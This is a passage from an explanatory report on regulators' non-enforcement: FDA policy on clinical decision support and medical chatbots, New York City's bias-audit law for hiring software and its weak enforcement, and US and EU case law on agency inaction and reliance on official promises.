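The FDA applied the guidance while the petitions were pending. In September 2023 it sent a warning letter to Abiomed, which makes a pump for failing hearts. Abiomed had not sought approval for software that worked with the pump's controller, and it argued that some of the software's functions were exempt decision support. The FDA disagreed, pointing to the software's time-critical alarms, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. BioWorld's *Abiomed stung by FDA's final guidance for clinical decision support* presented the letter as proof that the agency was enforcing the guidance. That December, *Abiomed warning letter for final deviation seen as opening salvo* (McCarty, 2023) reported on a conference where participants talked of more enforcement to come.

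A company selling sepsis alerts could have read the FDA's letter to Abiomed as applying to its own product or not. Abiomed's software was part of a critical-care system built around a heart pump, which is very different from a score in a patient's record. But the FDA's objection to time-critical alarms applied equally to sepsis alerts.

The FDA rarely sends warning letters about software of any kind. The consultancy Innolitics sorted 3,612 FDA warning letters and found 263 about medical devices, 83 of which involved a device that was or contained software. Even if all 83 were about decision support, they would make up only 2.3% of the total. The FDA can also raise concerns with a company privately, so the published letters understate how often it intervenes.

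Two FDA letters to companies outside decision support show what a recipient stood to lose. Exer Labs had sold AI software under an exemption for low-risk devices, and the FDA told it to stop selling the product for uses that went beyond the exemption. Exer appeared to keep selling the software with much more modest claims, according to Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices*. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorized device. WHOOP publicly said it "respectfully" disagreed. Six months later the FDA revised its policy on wellness products and described a product much like WHOOP's as acceptable, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) observes.

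More cautious companies did worse. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device makers, write that smaller companies would ask the FDA about wearables that resembled the big technology companies' products and learn that their own products counted as medical devices. The smaller companies then had to follow that answer, while their larger competitors kept selling.

### Language models that would not stay within the rules

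A chatbot that gave doctors only lists of options with reasons might stay outside the device definition. In a study published in March 2025, Gary Weissman and two colleagues tested whether a developer could keep GPT-4 and Llama-3 to such answers by instructing them to do so. The researchers played a clinician who enters details of a case, asks for advice, and asks again as the patient's condition changes. Their prompts drew on the FDA's guidance and included one or more examples of answers that would not make the software a device. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, they ran every combination of inputs five times.

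Despite the instructions, both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, most often in emergencies, Weissman said in Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. In a case of probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which requires a trained clinician.

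The study shows that a company offering such a language model to doctors could not rely on a prompt to keep it exempt. It doesn't show that anyone was selling an illegal device, since a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends, and most language models carried a disclaimer against clinical use. Both models tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may follow the instructions better. But in an emergency the FDA would object even to a perfect list of options, because it assumes a doctor has no time to check them. Weissman notes that nobody has properly tested that assumption.

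### What the FDA agreed to leave alone

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation". The main change was an announcement that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other criteria. The FDA also dropped the statement that a risk score makes software a device, and included some risk scores among the products for which it does not intend to enforce the requirements.

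The guidance pairs examples to show where the forbearance stops:

| The FDA intends to leave alone | The FDA still means to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a course of care for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
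| Summarizing a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Analyzing the image itself |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in the hospital from near real-time readings |

The FDA still treats an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, although it moved most of its discussion of urgent decisions from one criterion to another. Hospitals that use alerts the FDA hasn't reviewed are therefore still relying on it not to enforce its rules, without a published statement that it won't. The maker of a chatbot that suggests one diagnosis to a doctor may now have such a statement.

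That statement is hard to apply because the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". In its example of diagnostic software, a single answer is acceptable when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A chatbot would have to recognize those cases and offer several possibilities in all the others. If it confidently names the wrong disease, the right one was also an appropriate option, so the FDA's promise not to enforce arguably never covered that answer. The FDA will not be checking, and the developer can tell whether the promise applies only if it knows how accurate its product is.

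The law firm Covington notes that the guidance also doesn't define "time critical". In the guidance's examples, a prediction for the next 24 hours is too urgent and one for the next 90 days is not, but it's unclear from them how the FDA would treat a prediction for next week. Covington also says the guidance doesn't address AI, which is nearly right, since the text mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a developer might describe to doctors.

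The FDA made these changes without first inviting public comment. Its rules allow this for minor revisions, but Arnold & Porter doubts these were minor and thinks opponents might challenge them in court on that ground. Skipping comment also made the changes faster, and a later commissioner could try to undo them the same way.

### Legal, low priority, or wrong

Lawyers gave software companies different accounts of how this affected their legal position. Some treated the newly tolerated software as legal. Cooley told clients that software giving a single recommendation "can be considered non-device". AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says such software "qualifies as non-device", although the summary also mentions enforcement discretion.

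The FDA, by contrast, still considers the tolerated products devices, but has chosen not to pursue them. Faruq and Deoras (2026) presented *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* at a March 2026 webinar and marked each tolerated example as failing the recommendation criterion. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* correctly describes the software as technically still regulated but a low priority for the agency. Gonzalez and Newberger see little practical difference for developers, except that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need.

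That exception could matter a great deal if the FDA withdraws the policy. A company that believed its product was legal would then be selling an unauthorized device, perhaps without the studies it would need to apply for authorization. A company that understood it was merely a low priority would have had a reason to run those studies in the meantime. The policy protects neither company from private lawsuits, and Arnold & Porter warns clients that they could still be liable when a product malfunctions or someone misreads its results.

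Other companies and lawyers thought the guidance itself was wrong. In response to the 2022 version, King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the statutory test is only whether software supports or provides recommendations, and that the statute doesn't mention risk scores, urgency or the number of options. This is a serious argument. According to Covington, the FDA had relied on the plural "recommendations". That is a weak basis for requiring a list, since a program that gives each of a thousand patients one recommendation has also provided recommendations. The FDA's concern about urgency has firmer support in the statute, which requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for the advice.

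A company that thinks the guidance is wrong can lawfully depart from it, because guidance isn't binding. But it risks a court disagreeing, and Abiomed received a warning letter despite its arguments. When the FDA retreated in 2026, it changed only what it would enforce and kept its reading of the statute.

### Useful tools sooner, or untested ones

The best argument for the forbearance is that the old policy could make software worse. Covington explains that to escape regulation, a developer seemed to need to list several options even where good practice allowed only one, and adding inferior treatments doesn't help patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) adds that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents the companies that would benefit, but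 the sepsis alerts support part of its claim, because they reached hospitals years before the FDA authorized Prenosis's product.

They are also the best evidence for the other side. In 2021 researchers examined a sepsis tool from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, that hospitals had already widely adopted. According to MedTech Dive, the tool correctly predicted the risk of sepsis only 63% of the time before clinicians stepped in. FDA review might not have caught the problem, but it would have required someone to check for it before the tool was sold.

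The 2026 guidance leaves much of this checking to doctors and recommends that developers describe their data and validation studies in plain language. Those descriptions may be enough for an antibiotic recommendation, which a doctor can compare with a guideline, but they are much less useful for a risk score. If software estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack at 12% and the patient stays well, the doctor learns almost nothing about whether 12% was right. Errors in risk scores show up only across many patients, and developers and large hospitals are far better placed to find them. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has often been too strict with low-risk software, but they still worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

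Forbearance also affects competition, because a developer that pays for FDA review has to compete with others that skipped it. Unless the agency acts against those others, as it eventually did against unapproved colchicine, developers have little reason to follow Prenosis in seeking review.

### Chatbots for doctors and patients

The January guidance still treats chatbots that advise patients as devices. Other FDA policies leave some simple symptom checkers alone, but Covington found the boundary unclear. Companies have tried to stay outside FDA oversight through their marketing. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' health records, is not a tool for diagnosis or symptom screening. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a claim alone cannot keep a product outside that oversight, especially since OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely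 ask its original chatbot about their health.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. The agency proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. By that measure, a chatbot that drafts a note for a doctor to correct would be much less risky than one that orders treatment.

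The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. The Chamber asked the FDA not to regulate software that falls outside the statutory definition. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that lawyers questioned whether the agency has any authority over AI that can do a doctor's job.

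The discussion paper makes it harder for a chatbot company to assume that the FDA has overlooked its kind of product. But the paper includes no promise to refrain from enforcement and no date when enforcement will begin, so the company still has to decide whether to seek authorization now or wait.

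## Hiring: New York City's audit law for automated tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require employers to test commercial hiring software for bias and publish the results. Very few employers published anything, and the city seldom acted against those that didn't. Its inaction is harder to interpret than the FDA's inaction on sepsis alerts, because an employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not be covered by it, and nobody can tell which from its website.

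### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such tools range from résumé scanners to programs that score candidates for "cultural fit". DLA Piper's note *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and it must tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

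The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 200 men and 120 women. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so men have an impact ratio of 1 and women have a ratio of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

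The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it might still be liable under other laws.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can miss a lot, criticizing measures that do not match how employers use the tools. For example, if a recruiter reads only the top thirty applications, most of those could be from men even when equal shares of men and women scored above the median.

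The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day after that. An employer that used one unaudited tool every day could owe $44,000 after 30 days and $546,500 after a year ($500 plus 364 × $1,500). The total might be much higher, because *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) finds the law unclear about whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting. The paper also notes that the law gives job seekers no right to sue over a breach, which leaves enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

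### How an employer can decide it is not covered

The law covers a tool only if it is a computational process based on AI, machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about hiring or promotion, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* (2023).

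The practical half gives employers most of their freedom. Under the department's rules, an employer meets it in any of three ways:

- it relies on the tool's output alone;
- it gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- it lets the output overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

An employer that counts the score from a résumé scorer as half of its hiring decision, the interview as 30% and references as 20% needs an audit. Another employer that rents the same scorer doesn't need one if it counts the score as 30% and the interview as 40%. The software scores applicants the same way for both employers, but each sets its own weights and decides for itself whether the law applies.

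The department took public comments on two drafts before it settled on this test, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Based on the proposed rules, the law firm Proskauer told clients that a tool was likely outside the law unless its output was the most significant or only factor in a decision. Inside Privacy described the final rule of April 2023 as expanding the definition, but Paul White, who audits companies' workforce practices, said several of his clients put their audits aside once it came out. They told him that people were involved enough in their decisions for the law not to apply.

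Fleischer-Black interviewed White and other lawyers and auditors in September 2023 for *NYC AI Audit Law*. One of them, the lawyer K.C. Halm, saw a flaw in the argument that human involvement exempts an employer from the law. If hundreds of people apply and the tool leaves 30 résumés for recruiters to read, the recruiters choose among those 30, but the tool alone has rejected everyone else. Halm thought this arguably brought the employer back under the law. That seems right, at least where recruiters never look at the lowest-ranked applications, which another interviewee, Jey Kumarasamy, said was often the case. Employers answered that they did not trust the scores blindly and sometimes departed from them.

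Companies had two other reasons for publishing nothing. Some discussed switching the tools off for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Others may have reasoned that they could "publish" an audit by giving it only to active candidates. The second reason is much weaker, since the rules require a summary on the employment section of the employer's website.

A year later, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. These employers' websites would look the same as those of employers that ignored the law.

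### Looking for audits on 391 websites

Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance by having people search as a job applicant would. They began with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, then added the country's top 100 internship providers and some employers from a pilot study. After removing companies far from New York, they drew 391 at random from the remaining 511.

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students received an hour of training and were told to save anything that might be relevant. In the first round, two students checked each employer independently. The researchers then removed false matches, such as diversity statements and financial audits, and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

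The students found 18 audit reports, from 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates, from 3%. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both. Students who found nothing had often clicked through well over a dozen pages.

These percentages could be off in either direction. They include employers found in the pilot study by searching for published audits, which probably raised the rate. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers emailed only to applicants. Cornell graduates also mostly go into professional jobs, and employers that hire warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

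Even a perfect search could not have shown how many employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, may be keeping its audit private, may send its notices by email or post, or may have put the documents where nobody finds them. Only some of these are breaches. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer has broken the law when no audit can be found.

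Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but nobody outside those companies could check. One employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered, so some of the 18 employers that posted audits may not have needed to.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year on a wider search that also covered the websites of auditors and software vendors. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. The gap suggests that some companies may be breaking the law, but it doesn't show how many, because some of this software only stores applications and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York.

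The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers erased last year's results by posting a new report at the same web address. Nobody has a list of the hiring tools in use in New York, whereas a clinical trial with missing results at least has an entry in a public database, so outsiders know it took place.

### Why it can be safer to publish nothing

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

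The simplest explanation is that employers publish good results and withhold bad ones. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Missing data may also make the published results look better than they are. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that many tools that appear to meet the four-fifths rule could be failing it, depending on the sex and race of applicants who did not report them.

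Fleischer-Black compared five of the first audits:

| Employer | Applications | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 263,064 | 0.90 |
| Bloomberg | 7,930 | 0.83 |
| NBC Universal | 4.1 million, pooled with other employers | 0.82 |
| Frito-Lay | Not stated | 0.62 |
| The Hartford | 140 and 136, for two jobs | 0.33 |

The Hartford's worst ratios came from groups of fewer than ten people, where selecting one more candidate could change the figure a great deal, and the audit included a warning that such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". Its tool was therefore not necessarily the most biased. But anyone who wanted to accuse one of these five employers of discrimination would probably begin with the number 0.33. The Hartford supplied that number by obeying the law, and a competitor could have avoided supplying one by ignoring it.

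Employers understood this risk. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, told Fleischer-Black that litigators, competitors or anyone else could collect the details of public audits. Federal officials who enforce discrimination law could also use them, and no safe harbor protects an employer when the evidence of bias comes from an audit the city required.

Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.75. If publishing it would raise the yearly chance of a discrimination suit by two percentage points, and a suit would cost $2 million, publishing has an expected cost of $40,000 a year. Withholding it risks $546,500 a year in city fines. The employer would expect to save money by withholding the audit unless it thought the city was at least 7% likely to impose the full fine. The lawsuit figures are invented, but they show how a small risk of a suit can outweigh a large fine that the city almost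 never imposes.

It is less certain that lawyers gave this advice. Wright and colleagues suggest that counsel may tell employers that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than producing evidence for a lawsuit, but they infer this from employers' incentives and the auditors' accounts. None of the lawyers Fleischer-Black quoted recommended withholding an audit that the law required. The researchers also write that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's fines, but one example they cite, a federal age-discrimination case against iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000, which is less than a full year of fines. The low likelihood of being fined is a better argument for silence.

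Withholding an audit is also risky. An applicant who sues may be able to obtain it through the court, and an employer that knew its tool had a ratio of 0.75 but told nobody and kept using it would be in a worse position than one that had published the audit. An employer that never orders an audit avoids this risk, so the law gives employers with doubts about their software a reason not to test it.

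Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and would require employers to send their audits to a common repository. Both changes would make silence easier to interpret. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 instead requires notices but no bias audits, and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge discrimination claims (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Connecticut employers could therefore benefit from testing their tools without having to publish bad results.

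### The Comptroller's test calls

The New York State Comptroller audited how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller concluded that the department's enforcement system was ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, to report problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper's summary says that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI, a consultancy that performs bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

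The department had also reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had used neither in making these decisions.

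The department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review could therefore lead to investigations of employers that had posted flawed audits, but it left out those that had posted nothing. Wright and colleagues believed the law gave the department no power to look for violations without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

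The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. Six months earlier, its commissioner at the time had told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new money for the work, and that it had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

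The point about resources is fair, because the city gave a consumer protection agency a technical law to enforce in a field it did not know. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score, and most who called the hotline might never have reached the department.

Mayuga did not promise to overlook any breach and set no date for enforcement to begin, though employers could easily have read an education-first approach as announced forbearance. The department often did not know whether a missing audit was a breach, so not every missing audit was a case of tolerated noncompliance. That term fits the flawed audits among the 32 companies better, because the department had those documents.

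The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, track when annual audits were due, consult the technology office, and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. It would not study why complaints were so rare or set up a process to look for violations beyond complaints. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might review some of them. The promises therefore added little risk for an employer that had published no audit and drawn no complaints.

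### A new commissioner in 2026

Soon afterward, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It also says algorithmic decision-making was among Levine's early priorities, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before an October hearing on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

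These changes address the department's old complaint about resources, but making enforcement a priority does not guarantee fines, and Levine has other priorities, including subscriptions, hidden fees and personalized prices. The count by Gerchick and colleagues ended more than a year before Levine arrived, so it cannot show whether more employers have published audits since.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a report on how automated tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change what Local Law 144 requires of private employers.

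Cunningham and Witt warn employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low exposure. Exposure to city fines was low for the law's first two years, but the warning is better advice now, especially for employers that decided the law did not cover them because people make the final choice. The department cannot check that claim from a website, but it could do so through the interviews and demonstrations it has promised. If it finds that recruiters read only the résumés that the software ranked highest, an employer will have trouble arguing that the score was a minor factor.

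## What courts make of long inaction

The New York State Comptroller could only advise the city to enforce its hiring law better, whereas a court can order a regulator to enforce a rule. American courts rarely do so, and they are nearly as reluctant to excuse a company because the regulator took no action against it for years. EU courts do more than American courts to help people who complain about a breach, but they offer little more help to companies that commit one.

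### Forcing a regulator to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney*, death-row prisoners persuaded an appeals court to order the FDA "to fulfill its statutory function". The court relied partly on a 1972 policy statement in which the agency described itself as "obligated" to investigate when an unapproved use of a drug became widespread or endangered public health. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1985. It held that the policy statement did not override a separate FDA rule requiring the agency's commissioner to object to any judicial review of enforcement decisions.

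The Court's reasoning applies well beyond the FDA. When an agency brings a case, judges can check whether it exceeded its powers, but a decision not to act gives them less to review. Such a decision also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive. But the Court set only a presumption against review, as the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* points out, and a challenger can rebut it by showing that the statute gives the agency guidelines to follow.

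Another group of death-row prisoners did that in 2013. They objected that the FDA was letting states import an unapproved anesthetic for executions. In *Cook v. FDA*, a federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency had no choice, because the statute says it "shall" refuse entry to such a drug. The provisions in the 1985 case had only authorized the FDA to act. The court upheld an order to stop the imports.

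The 1985 opinion also left room for challenges when an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or when it adopts a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its duties. As an example of abdication, the Court cited a 1973 case about a federal department that kept funding segregated schools.

In 2018 pediatricians and health groups challenged an FDA policy that let companies already selling e-cigarettes wait until 2022 to apply for the authorization the law required. In 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck down the policy and gave the companies ten months to apply. The judge could review it because the FDA had published a general policy with dates. If the agency had simply brought no cases, the challengers would have had much less to attack, so a cautious regulator has one more reason to stay silent.

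A challenger must also show an injury of a kind that courts recognize. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states sued to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not bring the case, because a party generally has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else.

People who complain to a data protection authority in the EU have a stronger position. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, they can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or leaves them without news of it for three months. They can also challenge its decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts must review such decisions in full, including their substance. (The British tribunal in the online advertising case would consider only procedure.)

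But complainants cannot choose the penalty. A German savings bank found that an employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission, and it disciplined the employee. The customer wanted the regional authority to fine the bank. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that an authority need not impose a fine, or use any other corrective power, when doing so is not necessary to fix the problem and enforce the law. An EU complainant can get a court to decide whether a company broke the law, which American complainants seldom can, but the company may not be fined even if it did.

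### When silence counted against the regulator

American drug companies send sales representatives to encourage doctors to prescribe their products. Federal law entitles most employees to overtime pay but exempts "outside salesmen". The companies had treated their representatives as exempt for decades, and the Department of Labor did not object until 2009, when it began filing briefs in lawsuits that representatives had brought against their employers. It argued that the representatives were not salesmen, because doctors only promise to prescribe a drug and do not buy anything.

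One of those lawsuits reached the Supreme Court as *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). Courts at the time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but all nine justices refused to do so in this case, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2012). The majority objected that the department had announced its view only after "a very lengthy period of conspicuous inaction", and thought the only plausible explanation for this was that the department had acquiesced. The majority wrote that companies can adapt to an agency's reading once they hear of it, but should not have to guess it in advance.

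Because of the department's silence, the court did not defer to its interpretation, but the silence alone did not decide the case. The majority read the law afresh and concluded that the representatives were salesmen. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp*. The four dissenters also gave the department's brief no special weight, but they thought that the law favored the employees. If one more justice had agreed with them, the company would have lost despite the decades of silence.

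The majority could infer acquiescence because the practice was old, open and well known. A bank whose employees text clients from personal phones would find acquiescence much harder to argue, since the regulator may not know how many do it. An employer that has published no audit of its hiring software would have the same difficulty.

Gibson Dunn expected companies to cite the decision to argue that long non-enforcement amounts to acquiescence. The decision has since become less useful because courts now defer to agencies less. In 2019 the Supreme Court narrowed deference to agencies' readings of their own regulations, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. A company no longer needs a history of non-enforcement to get a court to read the law independently, but it can still use that history to argue that the agency's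 new reading is unconvincing.

A regulator's past conduct can matter more when the regulator wants to punish a company for something it has already done. Three days after the overtime decision, in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters for isolated swear words and a few seconds of nudity. The Federal Communications Commission had toughened its policy after the broadcasts, and the Court held that it had not given the companies fair notice. Fair notice protects a company only from surprise penalties, so the commission could still apply a stricter policy to later programs. The argument is also little help where the rule was clear all along. Arete, the brokerage that had not kept its employees' texts, tried it and failed.

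### Why official promises seldom bind a government

American courts often give a company no more protection for relying on an official promise than for relying on silence. In a 1990 Supreme Court case, a retired Navy welder had asked federal staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. They gave him an outdated rule, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. The Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the money, and a mistake by federal staff could not authorize it.

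A promise not to enforce a law raises a similar problem, because if such promises bound the government, officials could suspend what Congress enacted. Courts are more sympathetic when officials have told people that their conduct is lawful. In a 1973 case, a chemical company prosecuted for discharging waste into a river argued that the Army Corps of Engineers had long read the law as forbidding only waste that obstructed ships. The Supreme Court held that the company must have a chance to prove that the Corps had misled it.

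Price's *Reliance on Nonenforcement* deals with the harder case, in which officials acknowledge that conduct is illegal but promise not to enforce the law against it. He argues that courts should generally not protect people who rely on such a promise, because that would let the executive change the law in practice. He would make exceptions where the unfairness is especially severe or the threat to the separation of powers is limited. In *Zach Price on Reliance on Executive Nonenforcement*, his colleague Dodson compares non-enforcement to a police officer letting a speeding driver off with a warning, which few drivers would take as permission to speed home.

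One possible exception concerns businesses that sold marijuana while federal policy was to leave them alone. They had to report their activities to state authorities, and those reports documented their own federal crimes. *When Due Process Reliance Defenses May Bar Enforcement*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, argues that the federal government should not be able to use the reports against them, although it could still prosecute with evidence it found itself.

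Fan goes further in *Legalization Conflicts and Reliance Defenses*, arguing for a full defense when the officials in charge of enforcing a criminal law expressly acquiesce in another government's decision to legalize the conduct. Without that defense, she argues, people could be prosecuted for conduct that the officials' statements led them to think was safe.

Fan's argument is persuasive for a shop owner who read the Justice Department's guidance and opened a business. A defense limited to conduct before the guidance ended would also let a new government enforce the law from then on. But Price's concern remains even with that limit. If companies knew that courts would honor every promise not to enforce a law, a president could use one to suspend a law for a whole term. Large companies with their own lawyers are also better able than a shop owner to understand that a promise may not last.

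Protection from Congress is firmer, though it has limits too. Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to prosecute people who comply with their state's medical marijuana law. A federal appeals court enforced that ban in 2016, but it warned that Congress could restore the funding and that the government could then prosecute people for what they had done while the ban was in force.

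### Legitimate expectations in the EU

Under EU law, companies can invoke the protection of legitimate expectations, a principle that can prevent an authority from going back on an assurance. The Court of Justice has applied it to the European Commission's published guidance. In a case about Expedia and the French railway's online travel agency, the Court noted that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidance and must not depart from it. According to JD Supra's summary, the notice at issue bound only the Commission. Expedia argued that its agreement fell within the notice's safe harbor, but the French competition authority still pursued it.

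Other assurances were worth little to Schenker, a freight company. Schenker and 30 other companies belonged to an Austrian group that agreed on freight rates. In 1996 Austria's Cartel Court declared the group a "minor cartel", which Austrian law allowed, and a specialist law firm agreed. In 2007 the Commission announced that its officials had made surprise visits to freight companies. A Vienna court found that the companies were not at fault because they had relied on the ruling and the legal advice.

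The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. According to its press release, *Judgment in Case C-681/11 Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde, Bundeskartellanwalt v Schenker & Co. and Others* (2013), only "precise assurances by the competent authority" can create a legitimate expectation. A lawyer's opinion cannot create one, and neither can a national competition authority, because it has no power to declare that conduct complies with EU competition law. In this case, the Austrian court had also considered only Austrian law.

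European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) said the judgment appeared to end individual guidance from national authorities, which could no longer reassure anyone. That leaves a company with an honest doubt fewer people to ask. A court ruling and a specialist's advice did not protect Schenker, so a regulator's silence would do even less to protect a company that has received no assurance at all.

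### The TikTok letters

Apple and Google have about as explicit a promise of non-enforcement as a government could write. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act took effect on January 19, 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each American user a company helps reach the app. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a single company could in theory owe $850 billion.

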